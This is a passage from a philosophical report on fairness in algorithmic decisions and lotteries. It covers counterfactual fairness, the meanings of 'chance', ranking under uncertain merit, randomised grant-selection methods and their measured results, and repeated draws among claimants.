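Group rates can also change while the treatment of each person stays the same. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes this point with people sorted into two rooms, whose scores are their true chances of having some trait. Suppose the trait is reoffending and a program flags everyone with a score above 0.5. The first room holds 100 people with a score of 0.8 and 100 with a score of 0.2. On average, 100 people in this room will not reoffend, and the program flags 20 of them, or 20 percent. The second room holds 40 people with a score of 0.8 and 160 with a score of 0.2, so on average 136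 will not reoffend, and the program flags 8 of them, or about 6 percent. Someone with a score of 0.8 is flagged in either room, but if the group's rate were that person's chance of being flagged, moving from the first room to the second would cut it by more than two thirds.

Castro and Loi leave room for a weaker version of Holm's idea, in which equal rates give equal chances to "statistical individuals", such as the average man who would repay a loan and the average woman who would. They say that much work is needed to tell whether this is enough. One difficulty is that in Broome's theory claims belong to actual people, and a statistical individual is not an actual applicant.

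### What would have happened otherwise

In his 2024 article, Castro tries to save the link with Broome by changing what counts as equal treatment. He starts with a kidney lottery in a deterministic world, where earlier events settle everything that happens later. The winner was certain to win, but Castro doesn't think this makes every lottery unfair. In a fair draw, unlike one rigged for a friend, nobody loses because of whom they know. So if the winner has friends on the hospital's staff, we should ask whether any loser would have won if they had been friends with the staff instead. If not, friendship didn't decide the draw.

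The general test is whether the result would have changed if a feature irrelevant to the claim had been different. Castro borrows a way of applying it from the computer scientist Matt Kusner and colleagues, who call it counterfactual fairness. In a simplified example, a law school uses a program to predict applicants' first-year grades from their university grades and their scores on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. It admits people with a predicted average above 3.7. One applicant, a white man who rates 7.5 out of 10 for both ability and conscientiousness, has a grade average of 3.5 and an LSAT score of 150. The program predicts 3.8, so the school admits him.

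To run the test, the school needs a causal model, a set of equations for how race, sex, ability and conscientiousness affect grades and LSAT scores. Suppose the equations give a Black woman with the same 7.5 on both qualities a grade average of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 145. The program would predict 3.5, and the school would reject her. If a claim to a place depends only on ability and conscientiousness, the school has treated two equal claims differently, even though the program never saw anybody's race or sex.

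Unlike equal error rates, this concerns what caused each person's result. It works for lotteries and for fixed rules, even if every chance is 0 or 1. It also gives group rates a modest use as evidence. Nobody can observe how an applicant would have fared if they had been of another race, so Castro accepts that we can detect unfairness only indirectly. A large gap between groups is one sign that race is affecting the results.

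It is much less clear that the test can separate a lottery from a ranking. Castro says that a feature is the wrong sort if it gives nobody a claim. Taken strictly, this rules out every lottery, because Ben would have won if he had held Ada's ticket, and a ticket number gives nobody a claim. If the test covers only features such as race, sex and friendship, lotteries pass, but so does the patient-number rule, as long as those features don't affect the numbers. To accept the ticket and reject the patient number, Castro needs another difference between them. The obvious one is that the hospital hands out tickets for this decision in a way nobody can predict, but that brings back the idea of chance that the test was supposed to replace.

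Castro also needs to account for claims of different strength, which equal error rates don't reflect. He suggests considering how easily each person could have won. If people with stronger claims have two tickets in a draw and everyone else has one, those with two win in more of the situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. This is true even if the actual result was determined in advance, and Castro thinks it goes at least some way towards fairness. Spiekermann's answer to the loser, that they could easily have won, relies on a similar idea.

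The same idea applies to selection without a draw. Castro imagines a law school whose applicants all take the LSAT three times, with random errors in their scores. The school could count only the best score or the best two. Suppose a qualified applicant reaches the required mark in 80 percent of sittings and an unqualified one in 30 percent. If one good score is enough, 99 percent of qualified applicants and 66 percent of unqualified ones get in. If the school requires two, 90 percent and 22 percent get in. The stricter rule rejects more of the qualified applicants, but it gives those with stronger claims a much clearer advantage.

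Castro compares selecting people by a test with selecting them by their parents' level of education, and supposes that both methods are equally accurate overall. A qualified applicant who failed the test might well have passed on another day, but one whose parents left school early would have needed a very different family history to be selected. This difference does not show up in error rates, and it is the best reason for using Castro's account alongside them.

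However, the account doesn't make people's prospects proportional to their claims. Neither way of counting LSAT scores was designed to match any ratio of claim strengths, and Castro leaves open exactly how to measure the closeness of an alternative situation. The account also implies that ranking by a noisy test already gives something like a chance to an applicant who just missed the cutoff, because that person could easily have passed. Such a ranking gives no such chance to people far below the cutoff, or to anyone whose score depends on settled facts such as age.

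### Equal prospects for people who are equally deserving

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, stop looking for individual chances. On their principle, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever socially important group they belong to. They write *J* for the justifying features, such as need or merit, *G* for the group and *U* for the benefit or harm that a decision brings. For any groups *g* and *g′* and any value *j* of the justifying features, the average benefit must be the same:

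E(*U* | *g*, *j*) = E(*U* | *g′*, *j*).

They illustrate the need for the principle with a fallible teacher who grades papers from 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students.

| Students | Papers that deserve an A | Of these, given an A | Papers that deserve a B | Of these, given a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 102 | 2 | 201 | 200 |
| Muslim | 201 | 200 | 102 | 2 |

Each grade is right two times out of three for both Buddhist and Muslim students, so the predictive values are equal. But among students who wrote an A paper, only 2 percent of the Buddhists got an A, compared with more than 99 percent of the Muslims. If the quality of a paper is what justifies its grade, the teacher's grading fails the principle. The choice between error rates and predictive values therefore depends on a prior moral judgement about what justifies unequal results.

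The principle leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose innocent people born on odd dates are more likely to be acquitted than those born on even dates. This is unjust, because they all deserve the same result, but the procedure may still be fair if the luck doesn't favour any socially important group. Loi and colleagues present the principle as only a necessary condition for fairness, so a procedure that passes could be unfair in another way. The principle is stricter than Castro's test in one respect. Suppose a teacher marks young students' papers less accurately, and one religious group has more young students. Changing a student's religion alone might not change the grade, but Loi and colleagues still call the result unfair to the group if the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society.

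Lotteries satisfy the principle, and so can a fixed rule. For example, a rule that wrongly flags 20 out of 100 harmless people in every important group passes, although everyone's chance is 0 or 1. Loi and colleagues say that Broome's requirement is far stronger, and they think it is unlikely to explain the usual measures, since most algorithms are deterministic given their inputs. Their principle is a sensible check on a ranking, but it gives an organisation no reason to replace the ranking with a lottery. Ben also can't use it to object to the patient-number rule, unless the numbers happen to favour some group.

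### Three things "chance" could mean

Ben complained that he had no chance, which could mean several things. An *objective chance* is a fact about the world, whatever anyone believes. On the strict view, the entire state of the world fixes it, so in a deterministic world every objective chance is 0 or 1. Chance can also be relative to what someone knows, so Ben's chance is a half if that person's evidence favours neither patient. Or having a chance can mean that nobody involved can predict the result.

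A story from Elster shows why the last two differ. Darius and his rivals agreed that the empire would go to the man whose horse neighed first when they met at a certain place. As far as the rivals knew, the contest was open, but Darius had arranged for his horse to be there earlier with a mare, so it was likely to neigh. Elster's remedies are to let one person propose the event and another decide which result favours whom, and to use a past event, which nobody can influence.

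Computers usually produce "random" numbers by arithmetic. A *pseudorandom number generator* starts from a number called the *seed* and repeats a calculation to produce an irregular-looking sequence. A tiny one could multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, going through all the numbers from 0 to 15 before it repeats. Suppose Ada and Ben are on a list, and the kidney goes to the first of them if the generator's first number is below 8 and to the second otherwise. Eight of the sixteen possible seeds favour the first patient, so the draw is even if the seed is random. But if the program starts from 7 every time, the first number is always 6, and the first patient on the list always wins. If the hospital lists patients by number, the program then gives the same result as the patient-number rule.

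A deterministic generator's sequence isn't random in one technical sense, because a program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. Elster argues that this kind of randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair lottery. If a school shares out ten goods among twenty pupils by matching an irregular sequence to the alphabetical list, the pupils can still suspect that somebody chose the sequence to help a friend. And if an unbiased device happened to pick every other pupil, they would have no complaint.

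The table applies the senses of chance to three ways of choosing between Ada and Ben, who are alike as far as anyone can tell. Nobody has looked up the seed of the fixed-seed program, and the ranking formula is too complicated for anyone to foresee who will come first. The last row adds a looser kind of objective chance, which some philosophers accept even in a deterministic world. It is the probability given all the evidence anyone could collect before the decision.

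| Sense of chance | Coin toss in a deterministic world | Generator with a fixed seed | Ranking that nobody can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective, strict | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Relative to what Ben knows | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Unpredictable to everyone involved | Yes | Yes, until somebody looks up the seed | Yes, until somebody runs the program |
| Objective, given all obtainable evidence | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

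Only the last row separates the coin from the ranking. On the strict view, if the world is deterministic, no lottery gives anyone a chance between 0 and 1, and Broome's advice to hold one would be pointless. The second and third rows count an obscure ranking as a lottery, so they don't distinguish it from the coin. An equal lottery therefore needs the looser objective reading. The coin qualifies because nothing anyone could find out beforehand about Ada, Ben or the coin would favour either patient. The ranking fails this test because anyone with the records and the formula could run the program and see who wins.

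A ranking's result can be unpredictable on the looser reading too, for example if it depends on an exam that applicants haven't taken yet. But evidence about the applicants would usually help predict the result, so two people with equal claims would seldom have equal chances.

One could object that ignorance is enough for fairness. Henning answers that if chances were only a matter of what the patients believe, they could never be mistaken in thinking a lottery fair. Yet people do seem to make this mistake, as with the weighted coin that everybody trusted. Wasserman requires only that the odds be even as far as people know, so he would accept that coin. It is then hard to see how he could deny that the ranking is a lottery, at least the first time the hospital uses it. Broome, who sides with the loser, can reject both the coin and the ranking. Anyone who opposes deterministic rankings for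 lack of chance therefore has to agree with Broome about the coin.

The same problem can arise in the weighted lotteries that Jain and colleagues propose, because a lottery program that always starts from the same seed is as deterministic as the ranking it replaces. A hospital can avoid this by closing the list of patients, then rolling dice in public and using the result as the seed. With enough dice, nobody could predict the seed before the roll, and afterwards anyone could rerun the program to check that the hospital had followed it.

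## Whether uncertain scores call for a lottery

A hospital might toss a coin to decide whether Ada or Ben gets a kidney because their claims are equal, or because it can't tell whose claim is stronger. Broome's argument rests on equal claims, and it would hold even if the hospital knew everything about both patients. Suppose instead that one of them needs the kidney much more, but the tests are too crude to show which. Someone who knew which wouldn't toss a fair coin. Broome would give the needier patient better odds, and Hooker would give that patient the kidney.

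Organisations that award research grants by lot often fail to distinguish between applications that are equally good and applications that reviewers can't tell apart. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* describes draws among applications that are "largely indistinguishable or 'equally good'". But reviewers may be unable to tell two applications apart even when one is far better. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued for lotteries on the grounds that review panels can't rank proposals accurately enough to find the best ones.

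If the evidence is evenly balanced, uncertainty about whose claim is stronger can support a lottery much as equal claims do. The hospital can't match chances to claims whose strength it doesn't know, and it has no reason to favour either patient. A coin toss treats them alike, though Henning would say that an unbiased doctor may simply pick one.

A lottery is harder to justify when the evidence favors one claimant. Suppose the tests make it 60 percent likely that Ada's claim is stronger than Ben's. If the hospital always picks Ada, it mistakenly satisfies the weaker claim 40 percent of the time, and giving Ben any chance raises that figure. The case for a lottery has to be that it shares the mistakes more fairly, since a hospital that always picks Ada makes all its mistakes at Ben's expense.

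### Giving people the rank they probably deserve

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, turn this thought into a rule. Their axiom is that if A has at least as much merit as B with probability ρ, a fair rule should treat A at least as well as B with probability ρ. Merit can be a qualification or a need, so it is close to what this report calls the strength of a claim. For longer lists, they require that, for every k, each person's chance of being ranked in the top k be at least the probability that they belong there.

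To follow the rule, a program needs a probability distribution for each person's merit. It draws one value from each distribution and ranks people by the values drawn. Ada's value will be higher than Ben's 60 percent of the time, so her chance of ranking above him equals the probability that she deserves to.

An organisation can also compromise between this fully fair rule and the usual ranking by expected merit, the average of the merits a person might have, for example by tossing a coin to choose which rule to use. If Ada's expected merit is also higher, the rules compare as follows.

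| Rule | Ada first | Ben first | The one with more merit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by expected merit | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Even mixture of the two rules | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Fully fair rule | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Fair toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues call the mixture half fair because it gives everybody at least half the chance that the full rule requires. With longer lists, a mixture usually gives up more than necessary, so they use linear programming to find the rule that gives up the least for a chosen degree of fairness.

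They also prove that ranking by expected merit is best for whoever makes the list, assuming that each placement is worth the person's merit multiplied by a weight for the position, and that higher positions never have lower weights. If a rule sometimes puts Ben above Ada although her expected merit is higher, swapping them changes the expected total by the difference in their expected merits times the difference in the weights, which is never negative. Repeated swaps turn any rule into the ranking by expected merit without ever lowering the total. For example, if Ada's expected merit is 0.6, Ben's is 0.5 and only first place counts, the ranking is worth 0.6. The fully fair rule, which puts Ada first with probability 0.6, is worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.56.

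The rule does not require measuring how much stronger one claim is than another, so it avoids the objection that nobody could calculate Broome's odds. But it also ignores the size of the difference. If the hospital knows for certain that Carla would live three days longer with the kidney than Karl would, the fully fair rule always gives it to Carla, which is the result Broome wanted to avoid. Karl has a chance only if the hospital is uncertain about merit.

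A person's chance also depends on the evidence about their claim, not on its actual strength. Ben has a 40 percent chance even if his claim is in fact the stronger, whereas Ada would have a 60 percent chance if hers were. On Broome's view, what the hospital owes Ben depends on his need. The axiom may still be a sensible way to act on poor information, but it does not follow from Broome's principle. Singh and colleagues present it as capturing a sense of fairness and do not try to prove it.

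One of their examples supports the rule for a different reason, which is that it gives a site a strong reason to learn more about people it has neglected. Suppose a job site can recommend one person. It knows of a majority-group candidate with a merit of 1 and ten candidates from an underrepresented minority. One of the ten has a merit of 1.1 and the others have none, but the site can't tell them apart. Ranking by expected merit recommends the majority candidate. The fully fair rule gives each minority candidate one chance in ten, for an expected merit of 0.11. Finding out who the best candidate is would gain the site 0.1 if it ranks by expected merit and 0.99 if it uses the fair rule. Until it finds out, though, the fair rule gives employers an unsuitable recommendation nine times in ten and never recommends the majority candidate, who is better than all but one of the minority candidates.

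In practice the loss in ranking quality may be much smaller. Singh and colleagues ranked sets of 40 films using a tenth of the ratings in a standard data set, which left the films' true average ratings uncertain. On a common measure of ranking quality, the fully fair rule scored less than one percentage point below ranking by expected merit, and at most 2 percent below it in the most extreme settings they tried.

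They then built a paper recommender for KDD 2020, a data mining conference held online. They randomly gave 213 users papers ranked by estimated relevance and 248 users the fully fair version. Users in both groups looked at about 54 papers on average. The fair version roughly halved the number of papers in the least-seen group. Its users read fewer abstracts (2.7 each against 3.7) but saved more bookmarks, and none of the differences in activity was statistically significant. A test this small could easily miss a real loss to users. The researchers also had to assume how uncertain the relevance scores were, and one dull recommendation does a reader little harm.

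### Selecting from ranges of possible quality

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah extend the point about expected merit in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). They prove that a funder who can assign a probability to every possible quality of every proposal never needs a lottery to maximise expected utility. A lottery is worth the average of the selections it might produce, so it can't be worth more than the best of them. Harsanyi reasoned similarly about the coin toss, and the proof likewise assumes that value depends only on which proposals win and how good they are. A funder who also values fairness in chances could reject that assumption.

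To explain why a funder might draw lots, Goldberg and colleagues therefore suppose that it has no reliable probabilities. It has only a range of possible quality for each proposal, such as the span from the lowest to the highest score its reviewers gave. Their method, called MERIT, works like this:

1. If two proposals' ranges overlap, treat their order as unknown. If one range lies wholly above another, treat that proposal as better.
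2. Consider every ranking that fits these judgements.
3. With k grants to award, find the chances that maximise the expected number of the true top k that win, under whichever ranking makes that number lowest.
4. Where one proposal is clearly better than another, move chance from the worse to the better until the better one is certain to win or the worse one has no chance.
5. Draw the winners with these chances.

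Suppose four proposals have ranges of 7 to 9, 4 to 8, 3 to 6 and 2 to 5, and each proposal's score is the middle of its range. The first is clearly better than the third and fourth, but the ranges of every other pair overlap. The table gives each proposal's chance of winning, in order, followed by the expected number of truly best proposals that win under the least favourable ranking.

| Rule | Chances, one grant | Worst case | Chances, two grants | Worst case |
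|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k selection | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Equal lottery among all four | 1/4 each | 0.25 | 1/2 each | 1 |
| MERIT | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.33 |

With one grant, either of the top two proposals could be the best. Top-k selection funds the first, which is the wrong choice if the second is better, so a funder that worries about the worst case should choose between them by lottery.

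This argument justifies a lottery as a way to protect the funder against a bad outcome, and the applicants' fair chances are a by-product. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a funder with trustworthy probabilities may do better to choose outright. Anyone who uses their argument to defend lotteries has to show both that the funder can't reliably estimate probabilities and that it should plan for the worst case.

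Step 4 of the method does protect applicants directly. Many funders set a minimum standard and hold an equal-chance lottery among the proposals that pass it. Unlike MERIT, such a lottery can reject the first proposal in the example and fund the third, even if every reviewer thought the first was better.

Goldberg and colleagues also test selection rules against three axioms, one of which is that increasing the number of grants should never lower any proposal's chance. MERIT violates this axiom. In the table, the second proposal's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when another grant becomes available. They prove that no rule can always satisfy this axiom and also do best in the worst case. A funder can force MERIT to satisfy it, but loses some worst-case protection.

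The Swiss National Science Foundation's lottery fails the same axiom. The foundation draws a line at the estimated quality of the last proposal the budget could cover. It funds proposals whose ranges lie wholly above the line, rejects those wholly below, and enters the rest in a lottery with equal chances. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the rule to real applications from 2020, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some applicants' chances from 75 percent to 52 percent.

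Another axiom rules out extreme instability. Under the Swiss rule, a tiny change in one estimate can switch the method from selecting the top proposals with certainty to holding an equal lottery among all proposals. The same can happen under an equal lottery whose cutoff moves with the scores. MERIT avoids this, leaving aside cases with only one winner or only one loser. It holds an equal lottery among all proposals only if all the ranges overlap, and it still uses some chance when all but one overlap.

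Under the remaining axiom, two proposals competing for one grant should swap chances if the funder reverses the quality scale. MERIT satisfies this axiom, but the Swiss rule does not. Suppose one proposal has an estimate of 0.5 and a range of 0 to 1, and the other has an estimate of 0.15 and a range of 0.1 to 0.2. The Swiss rule funds the first outright. After the reversal it should fund the second outright, but it holds a fair draw between them.

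Goldberg and colleagues compared the rules on 50 sets of scores simulated from the probability model that the Swiss foundation uses. MERIT selected about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss rule did, and about as many as top-k selection based on the model's ranking. Top-k selection from raw average scores did much worse because it didn't correct for some reviewers being harsher than others. In this test, that correction affected how many of the best proposals were selected far more than drawing lots did.

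On real scores from Swiss grants and two AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, MERIT's worst-case share of top proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss rule's. MERIT maximises exactly this worst case, so some advantage is expected. The method takes under five minutes on a laptop for more than 11,000 papers, but it is harder to explain than a cutoff and assumes that every applicant wants the same amount of money.

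How many applicants face a lottery, and with what chances, also depends heavily on how the funder sets the ranges of possible scores. When Goldberg and colleagues took the ranges from the foundation's model, MERIT put 3.4 percent of the 353 Swiss applications into a lottery, each with an even chance. When they instead allowed for every score that a missing review might have given, MERIT put in 26.9 percent, with chances between 75 and 94 percent.

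### Chances that rise in a straight line

The same three researchers worry about the opposite problem in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. Funders use lotteries partly so that trivial differences in scores won't decide who gets a grant, but such differences can still decide who gets into the lottery. At the conferences, with one paper in ten selected, they found cases where changing one review by one point changed a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points under MERIT and more than 50 under the Swiss rule.

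Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, starts with each applicant's average review score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose four applicants score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and compete for two grants. The funder first chooses a slope, say 2, and multiplies each score by it, which gives 0.4, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8. It then adds the same number to all four and treats results below 0 as 0 and results above 1 as 1. It picks the number that makes the chances add up to 2, the number of grants. Here that number is −0.6, and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The funder then draws the two winners with these chances.

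Suppose one more favourable review raises the lowest score from 0.29 to 0.31. Under an equal lottery with a cutoff of 0.3, that applicant's chance rises from 0 to 1/2, and the other three applicants' chances each fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, the applicant's chance rises from 0 to a little over 1 percent. Top-k selection gives the same result before and after this change, but if the two applicants on either side of its cutoff changed places, one's chance would fall from 1 to 0 and the other's would rise from 0 to 1.

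Chances always change gradually as scores change. If an applicant's score rises by a small amount, their chance rises by at most that amount times the slope. The funder must then lower the common number to keep the total at k, which takes away at most as much chance from all applicants combined as that applicant gained. The total change in all the chances is therefore at most twice the slope times the change in score.

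A gentler slope makes chances more stable but selects applicants with lower scores. The paper measures this loss by how much lower the winners' expected total score is than under top-k selection. It proves an upper limit on the loss and shows that no equally stable rule can have a much lower worst case. If one applicant in ten wins, the best possible rule could lower the limit by at most a tenth. In tests on conference papers and Swiss grants, the Clipped Linear Lottery also had a smaller loss than an equally stable rule that meets Jain and colleagues' condition that everybody get some chance.

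Strong stability can still lower the selected applicants' scores considerably. If the funder requires everyone's chances to be as stable as the average scores, which the paper regards as a natural standard, the slope is one half. An applicant who scores 0.2 higher than a rival then gets a chance at most ten percentage points higher. The loss in score is at most half the worst loss from an equal lottery among all applicants. The loss may be smaller with real scores, but a funder confident in its reviewers would probably choose a steeper slope.

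The Clipped Linear Lottery and MERIT protect applicants against different things.

| Property | Top-k selection | Equal lottery above a moving cutoff | MERIT | Clipped Linear Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More grants never lower anyone's chance | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A small change in a review changes chances only slightly | No | No | No | Yes |
| A clearly better proposal never loses to a worse one | Yes | No | Yes | Not always |

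The last two properties can conflict. If the ranges are narrow and none overlap, protecting clearly better proposals requires a strict ranking. A tiny change that reverses two proposals at the cutoff then takes one of them from certain to be funded to certain to be rejected. A funder can avoid the conflict by using wider ranges, but then fewer proposals count as clearly better.

Stability alone doesn't make a rule fair. The hospital's patient-number rule is perfectly stable because scores don't affect it. The Clipped Linear Lottery also has the continuity that Broome asked for. For any given set of scores, two people's chances differ by at most the slope times the difference between their scores, so people with equal scores get equal chances. The lottery gives very low scorers no chance at all, which Broome would question and Hooker would welcome.

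Broome's continuity argument would support a lottery of this sort even if the scores measured people's claims perfectly, whereas the fully fair rule of Singh and colleagues would then become an ordinary ranking. Uncertainty also means that, in practice, a small difference in scores may not reflect any difference in claims. In Singh and colleagues' example, a selector prefers a student with a grade average of 3.91 to one with 3.90. The choice is close to random, but the selector can defend it by pointing to a rule.

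### What grant lotteries have measured

Funders have used lotteries long enough to report some results. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funder to use one, in 2013. Its reviewers remove the weak proposals but don't rank the strong ones, which enter a draw. As Wu's case of the student grants suggested, grant applicants may have no claim to the money in Broome's sense, so these schemes are a better test of how lotteries work in practice than of his theory.

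The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany ran something close to a direct comparison of juries and lotteries. From 2017, the jury for its programme for risky research ideas chose its best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. Staff then put all the eligible proposals, including the jury's choices, into a lottery drum and drew the same number again. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60 percent of the projects in each group led to publications, and that patent applications didn't differ either.

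This fits Fang and Casadevall's doubt that panels can identify the best proposals, at least once they have removed the poor ones. But the evidence is limited. The programme funded only 183 projects in nine years, many of them before the lottery began, and whether a project published anything is a crude measure of its quality. Women's share of grants rose from about one in six to one in four, which Knoke attributes to the lottery's help for early-career researchers, among whom there are more women. In a survey, 92 percent of researchers with grants valued the lottery for promoting equal opportunities, though winning may have made them view it more favourably.

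In 2022 the British Academy began awarding small research grants by an equal lottery among applications that pass a quality check, which about 60 percent do. The number of applicants rose by about 70 percent, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17 percent of the awards, up from 11 percent. Their share of applications also rose six points, from 13 to 19 percent, so the change seems to have come mainly from who applied. The lottery may have encouraged them to apply, but the figures are little evidence that the earlier reviewers were biased against them. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the academy's head also reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants. Spiekermann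 would expect this if losers can be told that they could easily have won.

A German foundation for innovation in higher education holds its lottery before anyone reviews the proposals. In 2024 it received 5,792 eligible outlines, drew 500 of them, and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers chose 152 of these. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimated that writing and reviewing cost €4.2 million in working time. Based on what applicants said they would have done, they estimated that the cost would have been about €13.1 million if everyone who wanted to submit a full proposal had done so.

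Women received 47 percent of the grants in the two years with a lottery, compared with 38 percent the year before. But in that earlier year the foundation accepted applications in order of arrival, so the comparison shows that the lottery did better than a queue but not how it would compare with a ranking.

The German lottery is the purest case of a lottery held because nobody knows whose claim is stronger, and the foundation chose not to find out. An outstanding proposal had the same chance of reaching the reviewers as a hopeless one, about 9 percent. Saving thousands of people weeks of wasted work may well justify that, but on grounds of efficiency rather than fairness. Applicants seemed to see it similarly, since about 84 percent preferred the early lottery for the amount of work involved and only 35 percent preferred it for fairness.

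## Whether repeated decisions strengthen the case for chance

So far the hospital has tossed its coin once and acted on the result. In practice, new patients arrive after a draw, goods become available one after another, and people rejected by one organisation apply to another.

### When somebody arrives after the draw

Vong (2015), in *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, asked whether the result of a fair draw still holds when circumstances change. In his Stormy Seas case, sailor B has just beaten A in a draw for the only buoy when C and D fall into the sea. As Vong reads Broome, A has had a chance and drops out, and the crew draw again among the other three with equal odds. Each draw is fair on its own, but the series is unfair. Before the first draw, A and B each had a one-in-six chance of winning both draws (one in two, then one in three), while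 C and D have a one-in-three chance only because they fell in later.

Vong proposes that each sailor has two claims, a *procedural claim* to a fair chance of the buoy and a *benefit claim* to the buoy itself. A fair draw satisfies A's procedural claim even if A loses, but A is still in the water and keeps the benefit claim. Once C and D fall in, the first draw no longer counts as fair, because it left out two people with a claim. The crew should ignore it and draw again among all four.

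Broome objected that this gives B nothing for winning. If sailors kept falling in, B could win ten draws, lose the eleventh and drown. He suggested keeping B's win and adjusting the odds. The philosopher Marie Kerguelen Feldblyum Le Blevennec works out how in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*. The table shows each sailor's chance in the second draw, then their overall chance.

| Sailor | Equal draw among B, C and D | Equal draw among all four | Weighted draw |
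|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, overall 1/6 | 1/4, overall 1/4 | 0, overall 1/4 |
| B | 1/3, overall 1/6 | 1/4, overall 1/4 | 1/2, overall 1/4 |
| C | 1/3, overall 1/3 | 1/4, overall 1/4 | 1/4, overall 1/4 |
| D | 1/3, overall 1/3 | 1/4, overall 1/4 | 1/4, overall 1/4 |

In the weighted draw, B takes over the chance that A would have had. If B wins again and a fifth sailor falls in, B has four chances in five in the third draw and the newcomer has one. In general, when *n* sailors have already taken part, the next to fall in gets one chance in *n* + 1 and the current winner keeps the rest. Computer scientists call the same rule reservoir sampling and use it to pick an item at random from a list of unknown length. The rule also eases the worry about endless draws, because the hundredth sailor to fall in has only a 1 percent chance of taking the buoy from whoever holds it.

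Vong rejected Broome's suggestion because of another case. B wins a draw for a defective buoy, which would save a sailor but cause a lot of extra stress. The captain then finds a sound buoy, throws it to B and throws the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain about not getting the buoy from the draw, so Vong concludes that B's only claim was to be saved, and that winning a draw gives nobody a special claim in the next one. Feldblyum Le Blevennec replies that B doesn't complain because the change was to B's advantage. If B had won the sound buoy and the captain had thrown it to A, B could reasonably ask why after being rescued with the defective one.

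This reply commits Feldblyum Le Blevennec to saying that B, who won the red buoy, has a reason to complain about getting the blue one, even if the two differ only in colour. Few people will believe that, and the weighted draw can be defended without it. B can say that the first draw was fair between B and A, and that C and D falling in is no reason to give A a second chance at B's expense. A can answer that drowning is as bad as it was before. If Piller is right that losing a draw does nothing to satisfy a claim, A's claim is also as strong as it was before.

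Both procedures give each of the four sailors one chance in four, judged from before the first draw, so fairness in chances can't decide between them. The weighted draw has a practical advantage because it overturns fewer results. Oddly, though, if A drowns just after losing, B still has twice the chance of C or D in the second draw because B beat A, even though A is now dead.

### Five employers and one ranking

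Vong applies the theory to donated corneas, which become available over time. A job seeker also faces a series of decisions, but separate employers make them without knowing one another's results.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to five employers, and each employer interviews a quarter of them. If all five use the same ranking, they interview the same 250 people, and 75 percent of applicants get no interview. If each employer instead holds a separate lottery with equal chances, about 24 percent get none. The employers hold 1,250 interviews either way.

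| Interviews received | People, if all five employers share one ranking | People, on average, with five independent lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 237 |
| One | 0 | 396 |
| Two | 0 | 264 |
| Three | 0 | 88 |
| Four | 0 | 15 |
| Five | 250 | 1 |

Real employers fall between these extremes, as did the weighted lotteries that lowered the systemic exclusion rate in the simulations in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024). The example also fits interviews better than job offers, because someone with five offers turns down four, and the employers then move down the list.

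The improvement comes from the draws being independent, not from chance as such. If a software company drew one random list and sold it to all five employers, 750 people would again get nothing. Five deterministic rankings based on unrelated criteria would do as well as five lotteries.

Broome wrote about one good at a time, so it is unclear whether this is a gain in his sense. If each applicant has a separate claim to each interview, fairness in chances requires an equal lottery at each employer, and linking the draws makes no difference. Each applicant's expected number of interviews is 1.25 either way.

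The answer changes if each person has a single claim that any employer can meet, like Vredenburgh's disjunctive claim to a loan from one bank or another. The independent lotteries then satisfy 763 claims, and the shared ranking satisfies only 250. Broome can welcome that, but mainly because he thinks claims ought to be satisfied, which his theory treats separately from fairness. Vong could count it as a gain in fairness, since he assumes that fairness has an absolute element and that giving no one a chance is less fair than giving everyone the good.

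The interviews could also count as one good that employers can divide. There are enough to give everybody one and 250 people a second. Compared with that division, five independent lotteries are unfair in outcome, because they leave 237 people with nothing while others get three or four. The lotteries are still far more equal than the shared ranking.

All this assumes that applicants have equal claims. If the ranking is accurate, the 250 people at the top have the strongest claims to a first interview. They are less likely to still have the strongest claims to a fifth interview when most applicants have had none.

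### Why scale matters to Creel and Hellman

Creel and Hellman reach a similar worry, but they begin by arguing that a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces wrongs nobody. They call a method arbitrary when it serves the employer's own aims badly. An applicant who objects to such a method is in effect telling the employer "you have a duty to me to do what is good for you", and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. An employer does wrong if it breaks a promise about its criteria or rejects people because of their race, but the wrong lies in the broken promise or the discrimination.

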